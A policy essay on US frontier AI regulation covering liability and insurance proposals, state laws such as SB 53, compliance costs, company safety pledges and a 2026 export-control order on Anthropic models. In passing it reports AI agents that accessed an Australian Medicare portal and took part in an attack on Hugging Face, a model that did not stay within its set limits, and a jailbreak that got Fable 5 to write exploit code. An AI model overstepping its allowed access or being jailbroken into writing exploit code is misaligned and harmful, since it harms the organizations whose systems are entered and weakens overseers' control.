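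### Whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe

The largest developers could pay for a disaster that barely met the legal definition of a catastrophe, such as one that caused $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths valued at $10 million each. The same disaster might bankrupt a startup that had trained one very large model with investors' money, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when its possible liabilities exceed its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists several other distortions that weaken developers' incentives: a race for market share, overconfident founders, the chance of a government bailout, and safety research that each company pays for and its rivals can copy. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but the list is sound regardless.

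In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adapting existing tort law so that courts charge companies, after a small accident, for the larger disaster they risked. Suppose a model causes $10 million in damage, and the evidence shows that one in 10,000 such accidents would become a $1 trillion catastrophe. The company would pay the victim $10 million, plus $100 million in punitive damages to cover the expected cost of the catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages after it happened. Weil also wants courts or legislatures to hold developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, and to require them to carry insurance.

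Weil's proposal depends on small accidents happening before a larger one and sharing its cause. It also requires a jury to estimate a probability on which experts disagree. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example would reach that multiple. Legislation could remove some of these obstacles, but the proposal would then depend on new law.

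An insurer that will pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect the company, charge a careless one more, or refuse to cover it. But insured companies may also take less care because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers' efforts are most likely to outweigh moral hazard in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for products that hurt the customers themselves.

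He does not expect the market to provide this cover on its own, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He wants Congress or another lawmaker to require it and to bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. A specialized insurer would provide the cover, ideally one that the major developers own jointly. He also thinks insurance works best when the law makes one party liable without proof of fault. American law has handled nuclear accidents in roughly this way for decades. Operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a legal limit.

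Trout concedes that insurers have also failed as private regulators. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have rewarded companies for ticking boxes. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw pessimistic lessons for AI from cybersecurity, where insurers have had years of claims to learn from. Insurers have no claims history for frontier catastrophes. Requiring insurance would still force someone outside the laboratory to price the danger, and the laboratory would have to explain its practices to get a low premium.

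### Two liability bills and the reply that courts adapt

The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Their sponsors evidently doubt that current law reliably does this, and the Hugging Face case supports that doubt.

People who favor existing law reply that courts have always adapted old rules to new machines. Until 1916, for example, someone hurt by a defective car often couldn't sue the manufacturer, because the buyer's contract was with the dealer. New York's highest court changed that in a case against Buick, and other states followed without any statute on cars. Judge Conway's treatment of a chatbot as a product could begin a similar change. Whitmer also argues that existing law is enough for his case, and told Politico that there is "nothing magic" about the attack that would keep the same law from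 covering incidents involving other AI companies.

His own complaint weakens the reply somewhat, because its answer to the argument that the agents acted alone comes from a rule that California's legislature wrote for AI in 2025. That rule is short and created no regulator, so it also shows how small the necessary fix can be. Congress could do the same for federal hacking law with a sentence or two on when a developer is responsible for an agent's access.

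Courts also adapt the law slowly. Decisions take years, cases that settle produce none, and judges in different states can reach different answers. The slow pace was tolerable with cars because each crash hurt a few people. The two bills would give companies and victims an answer sooner, but they would set it before anyone knows much about how agents fail.

### Britain's experience with existing regulators

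Britain chose something close to the American administration's preferred approach in March 2023. The government white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* gave existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, five principles to apply within their own powers: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. It rejected a new AI statute and a new regulator, and the principles had no legal force of their own. In 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and offered £10 million to build their expertise.

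Britain relied on a new testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, to examine frontier models with the developers' agreement. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by September 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) still describes Britain as relying on regulators for each sector.

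In January 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images of real people that users had made with its Grok chatbot. Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of such images on the separate Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The regulator had the expertise and the will to act, but Parliament had written its powers for websites where people share content.

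In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. A single regulator would go against the core of the 2023 design, which assumed that each sector's regulator would deal with AI in its own sector. But the committee's concern is broader than frontier safety, and its call is stronger evidence that people need clearer rights when AI makes decisions about them than that AI laboratories need auditors.

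The British record doesn't predict exactly what would happen in the United States either. American plaintiffs have class actions, large jury awards and 50 attorneys general, so private and state lawsuits can cover more of what British regulators leave unaddressed. Britain has given its testing institute several years to examine models before release, which lawsuits can't do. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare written policies and not their results, also observe that existing instruments often don't directly address who may authorize, monitor or interrupt an AI agent that acts before a person reviews its work.

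## What frontier rules cost, and who bears it

A new rule can fill a gap in existing law and still do more harm than good. Opponents of frontier rules say the main harm is slower innovation. The largest figure they can cite comes from the trade group CCIA.

### The $600 billion estimate

Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, calculates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

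Wagener bases his estimate of the savings on contracts on the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over ten years. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research center, and that uniform rules would raise adoption among contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent gain, or $39 billion if contractors pass all of it on in lower bids. That holds only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If half of the contractors' staff already used AI and the number of users grew by 20 percent, adoption would rise by 10 points and the savings would be about $20 billion.

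The tax revenue matters much more. Wagener uses a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. He spreads that gain over ten years and multiplies each year's share by 17.3 percent, the usual ratio of federal revenue to GDP.

The arithmetic is correct, but Wagener credits preemption with the entire forecast effect of AI. The $561 billion would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP through 2035 when states kept their laws. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes its projections under current law, and according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget?*, its 2026 outlook already has productivity growing 0.1 percentage point faster over the next decade because of AI.

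Wagener's method allows a correction. If AI's economic gains rise in proportion to adoption, and preemption raises adoption by the same 20 percent he assumes for contractors, preemption would produce a fifth of the $561 billion. The other rows below use weaker assumptions.

| Rise in AI adoption due to preemption | Extra tax revenue | Contract savings | Total through 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's version (all of AI's gains; 20% for contractors) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
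| 20% for both | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| 5% for both | $28 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| 1% for both | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 percent, so the true figure could be in any of the lower rows. His estimates have also changed a lot. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which he published in May, estimated savings of up to $269 billion, using a Goldman Sachs growth forecast and a 25 percent productivity gain. In November he called the Penn Wharton forecast the most conservative of the leading estimates, yet he got more than twice as much tax revenue from it as from the Goldman Sachs forecast.

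Both versions also cover every state law that singles out AI. Wagener counts 131 such laws enacted in 2025, using a list last updated on July 10, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 or Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. His examples involve workplace software, such as a contractor that has to certify one model for California and another for New York. The frontier laws don't require certification or a separate version of a model for each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions and was not produced independently.

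### What a covered company pays

The published estimates of what frontier rules cost are few and rough. Will Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to estimate how much work the RAISE Act would create for a frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Chatbots can guess wrong, and these figures probably overstate the work required by the act Hochul signed, because the chatbots read the stricter June 2025 bill.

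Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), gives hourly rates for converting these hours into dollars. The highest is $395, the market rate for a contract software engineer. At that rate, the chatbots' highest estimate comes to about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold. The cost would be negligible for Alphabet, Google's parent, which took in about $350 billion in 2024.

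The same article discusses a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's 2023 order, which would have required quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the department that its estimate was far too low. An executive outside the frontier industry put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. The trade groups may be right, because the Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that federal paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. But even the executive's higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million.

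The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that Europe's duties for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build the model. It assumed San Francisco salaries, a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first, and five people working full time for three months on each model. That staffing comes to about 2,600 hours, close to Rinehart's top figure, although the two estimates used entirely different methods. One weakness is that the analysis priced the European Parliament's draft, not the final law.

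Opponents of AI rules can cite much higher European figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two of them: 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both figures cover AI systems in general, such as hiring tools, and the 17 percent comes from a study done in 2021, when the draft EU AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models.

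None of these estimates includes the cost of Illinois's annual audit. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company at the revenue threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue, and a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay 0.2 percent. Developers that sell in Europe have already done some of the work that the states require, since a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports are also part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This reduces the extra cost of complying with a state law.

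Delaying a release would cost a developer far more than paperwork, but none of the three state laws requires a delay. For example, if a new model would bring in $100 million a month and a federal evaluation held it back for two months, the company would collect $200 million later than planned or lose some of it to rivals. That $200 million is about 180 times the cost of the most expensive first year in Rinehart's estimates. The estimates above therefore can't establish that it would be cheap to adopt Sanders and Casar's pause or ARI's plan, under which a dispute over safeguards could stop a release with no time limit.

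### How many companies reach both thresholds

Few companies must carry the heavier duties, but nobody outside them knows exactly how many. CSIS looked at the database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation models use. As of May 2026, the database listed three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Shen and Lim count the same three in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

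Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of covered companies at five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its own count and with Epoch's data. Five to eight is still probably closer to the truth, because Epoch can list only models whose training it can estimate, and most leading developers have stopped publishing those details. Anthropic, which is missing from CSIS's count, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

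For now, frontier rules mostly do not reach startups. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the law, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. That cost will fall, and a threshold of 10^25, which the EU uses and Anthropic proposes for the United States, would already cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. One company may own many of these models, but the forecast suggests that small firms will rely increasingly on the revenue test for protection.

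### Whether the state frontier laws are a patchwork

Law firms describe the same three laws in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork". On the current texts, obeying one state's law would not force a company to break another's, because a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest.

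| Difference | What satisfies all three states |
|---|---|
| California allows 15 days to report an incident; New York and Illinois allow 72 hours | Report everywhere within 72 hours |
| Each state has its own office for summaries of internal-use risk | Send a similar summary to each office every quarter |
| New York and Illinois require companies to register | Register in both |
| Only Illinois requires an audit | Hire one auditor a year from 2028 |
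| California and Illinois have whistleblower rules | Combine the two sets of procedures |

Differences between state incident-reporting rules still take lawyers' time. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, written for companies' general counsels, points out that California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but that the law doesn't define the word. Even specialists can get the rules wrong, as CSIS did when it listed Illinois's deadline as 15 days, although the deadline in the act is 72 hours.

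The laws could diverge later. New York's new office can write regulations, while California's legislature has to change its definitions itself, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes strict rules on auditors' independence. If several states set their own safety standards, a developer might have to run several sets of tests on one model. This duplication would be expensive, but the laws would conflict only if one state required something another forbade.

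The patchwork complaint is much stronger for rules on how companies use AI. California's new chatbot law, for example, limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Connecticut has its own requirements for chatbots' programming and parental controls. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide must build different features for different states or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Employers face a similar mix. California's SB 947 bars them from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains, while Connecticut and Colorado require notices.

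Broader rules also cost far more in total than frontier rules because they cover so many more businesses. Economists working for California estimated that its privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses about $1 billion in the first year. If eight frontier developers each spent Rinehart's highest figure in each of three states, reusing no work, they would spend about $27 million in total. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that 65 percent of small businesses worry about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure doesn't measure actual costs, and none of those businesses are subject to the frontier laws' heavier duties.

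### Evidence from privacy and labor law

The best studies of regulation and innovation concern laws other than frontier AI rules. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs nearly every organization that handles Europeans' personal data. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. The number of EU deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. The study covers only the short run, and some investors may have delayed deals rather than abandoned them.

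Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Although some of the apps that left had few users, the researchers estimate that people's total benefit from apps also fell by about a third in the long run.

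Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Soon after the GDPR compliance deadline, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. The supplier market also became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its smaller rivals.

The GDPR's effects were large enough to make it hard to argue that regulation never slows innovation, but their size doesn't carry over to frontier laws. The GDPR reached tiny app makers, changed how products could work and carried fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The state frontier laws put their heavier duties on a handful of rich companies and mostly require documents. However, the GDPR favored Google because a compliance department costs about the same whether a company is big or small, and that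 is also true under frontier laws. A future law that drops the revenue test, as Google's own proposal would, could therefore favor big companies in the same way.

In France, many labor rules begin when a company reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that companies just below that size innovated less when demand for their products rose, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimates that this lowered total innovation in France by about 5 percent. An AI developer might similarly keep a model just under 10^26 operations or hold its revenue below $500 million. At the compliance costs estimated so far, few companies would give up growth to save a million dollars. If crossing a threshold meant waiting for government approval, more of them would try to stay below it.

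Researchers can't yet do studies like these for frontier laws, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The 2026 comparison by Prabhakar and colleagues covers only written policies.

### China and open-weight models

Kevin Frazier told a House Judiciary subcommittee that state laws could stall AI development while America's rivals push ahead. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026 independent assessments put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, which their developers don't let others download. The lead was that short even though American private investment in AI had been nearly 12 times China's in 2024, $109.1 billion against $9.3 billion. A compliance bill of $1 million would make no visible difference to that race.

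Requiring developers to wait two months before each release might reduce the American lead over China, since two months is between a quarter and two-thirds of the estimated lead. But a company that is waiting to sell one model can keep training the next, so it would lose customers more than research time. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would stop the research too, and an eight-month pause could erase the whole lead unless China also paused.

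*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, replies that the costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies and that China has been catching up even though it regulates AI more heavily at the national level. The first point fits the estimates above. The second is weaker, because Chinese laboratories might have caught up sooner with fewer rules, but it does show that fast progress is possible under rules that apply before release. Since 2023 China has required many providers of generative AI to pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public, which no American frontier law requires.

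Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that the best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. So if an American rule kept a dangerous hacking skill out of a closed American model, criminals might be able to download a model with that skill from abroad about half a year later. The delay would still give companies time to fix their software, but no American law can make it much longer without an agreement with China.

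The state laws may also not cover the cheaper Chinese models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. Even if every chip had run at its theoretical maximum of about 2 x 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 2 x 10^25 operations, a fifth of the laws' threshold. An American company that trained a much larger open-weight model would have to publish reports about it, though the reports would cost it no more than they would cost a closed developer.

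Open-weight developers would face much higher costs under a law that required them to control their models after release. If Representative Lieu's shutdown requirement covered downloaded copies, it would effectively ban large American open-weight models, because developers can't switch those copies off. People who wanted a large open-weight model would then have to use a Chinese one.

### Whether safety rules speed adoption

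Supporters of frontier rules argue that the rules speed up AI adoption, rather than slow it, by building trust and reducing accidents. CSIS suggests that a federal law based on the state laws could increase global trust in American technology, but it doesn't measure this effect. Evidence from other industries is mixed.

In late 2009, news reports revealed that CT scanners had given some patients far too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) compares patents and product approvals for radiation scanners with those for other medical devices before and after the scare. After it, companies invented more ways to reduce radiation and released more new products. Demand for safety can therefore stimulate innovation. But the demand here came from an alarmed public after an accident, so the study is only indirect support for a rule imposed before one.

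Driverless cars offer a second case. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company stopped driving nationwide, and a little over a year later General Motors gave up on robotaxis. Its rival Waymo kept expanding, which suggests that careful developers don't always suffer for the mistakes of careless ones.

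After a disaster involving a frontier model, officials might not draw such fine distinctions. They have already acted abruptly without a disaster. According to CSIS, on June 12, 2026 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That was much more disruptive than filing reports with three states. If a clear law made such orders rarer, it could save developers more than they spend on compliance, but nobody has yet measured this.

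### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has not stopped companies from releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within six weeks of the law taking effect. But this is a weak test of the law's cost, because the leading laboratories already published much of what it requires.

The release also led to the first public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments with the model and so might have violated the law. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

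Little official information about incidents is available. As of February, the Office of Emergency Services hadn't released its reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead, according to Mondaq's guide for general counsels. Scott Wiener, the law's author, said that month it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have had few reportable incidents or have failed to report them.

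California's government has already decided to go further. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two auditor laws on September 9, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On September 18 he signed an order that contemplates placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. On November 18 the state recommended new legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Such measures would cost developers more than SB 53 does, and no published estimate covers them.

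## What happens without binding rules: company promises and improvised government orders

Rules stricter than SB 53 would be hard to justify if companies and officials could keep frontier models safe without them. Companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted new models from two laboratories without any statute written for AI.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

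In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, and 16 companies had signed them by mid-2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and publish a report on each significant new model, but the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

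Outsiders had no way to tell whether the 11 companies that scored zero on that rubric had kept the promise. Those companies may still have protected their weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies against its own criteria rather than their promises. In its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential risks. Both assessments predate the models and incidents of 2026.

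### Promises that companies changed

ARI wants government to set safety standards partly because, it writes, each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over two years. Its article doesn't give examples, but there is a plausible one for each company.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company dropping a voluntary safety promise. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, drops that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company explained that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy also commits it to publishing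 risk reports and safety goals.

Supporters of binding standards cite the same competition as a reason for a common rule. A promise that applies only when no rival is close gives the least protection in a tight race, when a company is most tempted to cut its testing short.

OpenAI made a smaller change in April 2025. It revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent document, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met those conditions.

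Google's case was more a delay than a change to its promise. In March 2025 it gave the public access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental.

State law now covers only part of this behavior. A large developer that released a covered model without a report would probably break SB 53. But California, like New York, lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so Anthropic's change would be lawful. ARI's proposed federal minimum is meant to close that gap, since ARI says developers can now revise their commitments "at will".

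### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have also held back when no law required it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. In September, after further incidents with its agents, it paused training again, this time more broadly. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training for several weeks.

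OpenAI has also changed its procedures. Lehane says the company now isolates research systems more strongly and monitors everything its Astra model does, including its reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions, before more of OpenAI's staff could use it.

These steps are evidence that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's pause came about half a year after it gave up its general pledge, so dropping the pledge did not end the practice.

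Even so, the pauses in 2026 came after incidents, too late to prevent the first ones. The company decided when its safeguards were good enough to end each pause. OpenAI had also decided by itself to resume its hacking tests in July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had the authority to question that decision.

Competitors were also free to continue. Lehane acknowledges this problem by asking for shared standards, including international ones, on when development should slow or stop. He wants laboratories to start on industry standards "with or without government support", followed by mandatory federal rules.

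### The Medicare portal

Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack but took much longer to notify the people affected by a case in Australia. Its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10.

OpenAI therefore reported the access between 10 and 40 days after discovering it, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days is more than three times the 72 hours that New York's and Illinois's laws allow for reportable incidents. The delay before discovery may matter more, because OpenAI took at least a month to learn of the access, and no reporting deadline can start until a company notices what its agents have done.

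Yet the existing frontier laws would probably not have sped up the report. The three state laws require a report on loss of control only when someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, but it doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

The better remedy is a duty to notify affected organizations promptly, which Lehane proposed on September 9, the day before OpenAI told Australia about the access. The duty would apply when a model in development or testing gets around another organization's security controls and materially accesses its systems. If the agents got into the portal this way, the duty would have covered the case. It would need a specific deadline, though, because OpenAI might have argued that September 10 was prompt enough.

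### Whether SB 53 has made promises binding

SB 53 was supposed to make company promises binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The one prominent allegation under the law, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, shows how difficult that can be.

The dispute was about a passage in OpenAI's own framework that covers models with high cyber capability. The watchdog read it as requiring OpenAI to have safeguards against a model that deceives people or escapes control. According to Nolan's report in Fortune, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not.

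A court would therefore have to interpret a framework that the defendant wrote and can revise. Vague wording and fewer firm promises both help the company. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that fear of liability played a part, but a lawyer advising any large developer would now have a reason to recommend softer language.

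The state is not known to have fined or sued anyone under SB 53. The law is also hard to credit with changing how laboratories behave, since the leading ones already published frameworks and the law did not require the 2026 pauses.

The main effect of California's law so far may be to make companies' safety promises enforceable. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop systems it can't adequately safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". Before 2026, a company that broke such a rule would have faced mostly embarrassment. Now California can sue, although the maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the revenue from a major model.

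### The June order on advanced AI

Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to involve itself in model releases. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws, officials considered requiring government clearance for some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, according to the National Law Review. CAISI also began signing voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for national security risks.

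Trump signed a milder order on June 2. It asked for access to models about a month before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".

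Under the framework, a developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Only cyber capability determines whether a model is covered, so one that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order only "voluntary in form" because it creates classified benchmarks and a review window. Within ten days, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a license.

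### The license for Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a license. The letter covered access to two of Anthropic's models by any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down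 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

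Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several ways in which the letter stretched those powers:

- The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export.
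- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for every foreign person in the world.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. The lawyers take the bill as a sign that the department doesn't have that power yet. But they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

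### What the government was worried about

The letter did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic learned verbally that officials were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the restriction did little to keep the ability from attackers. The test resembles a16z's idea of marginal risk. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

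Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to CAISI. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what CAISI told Lutnick and when.

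Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. Kessler confirmed that such letters, unlike license decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies, so challengers are mostly left with narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground and others, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

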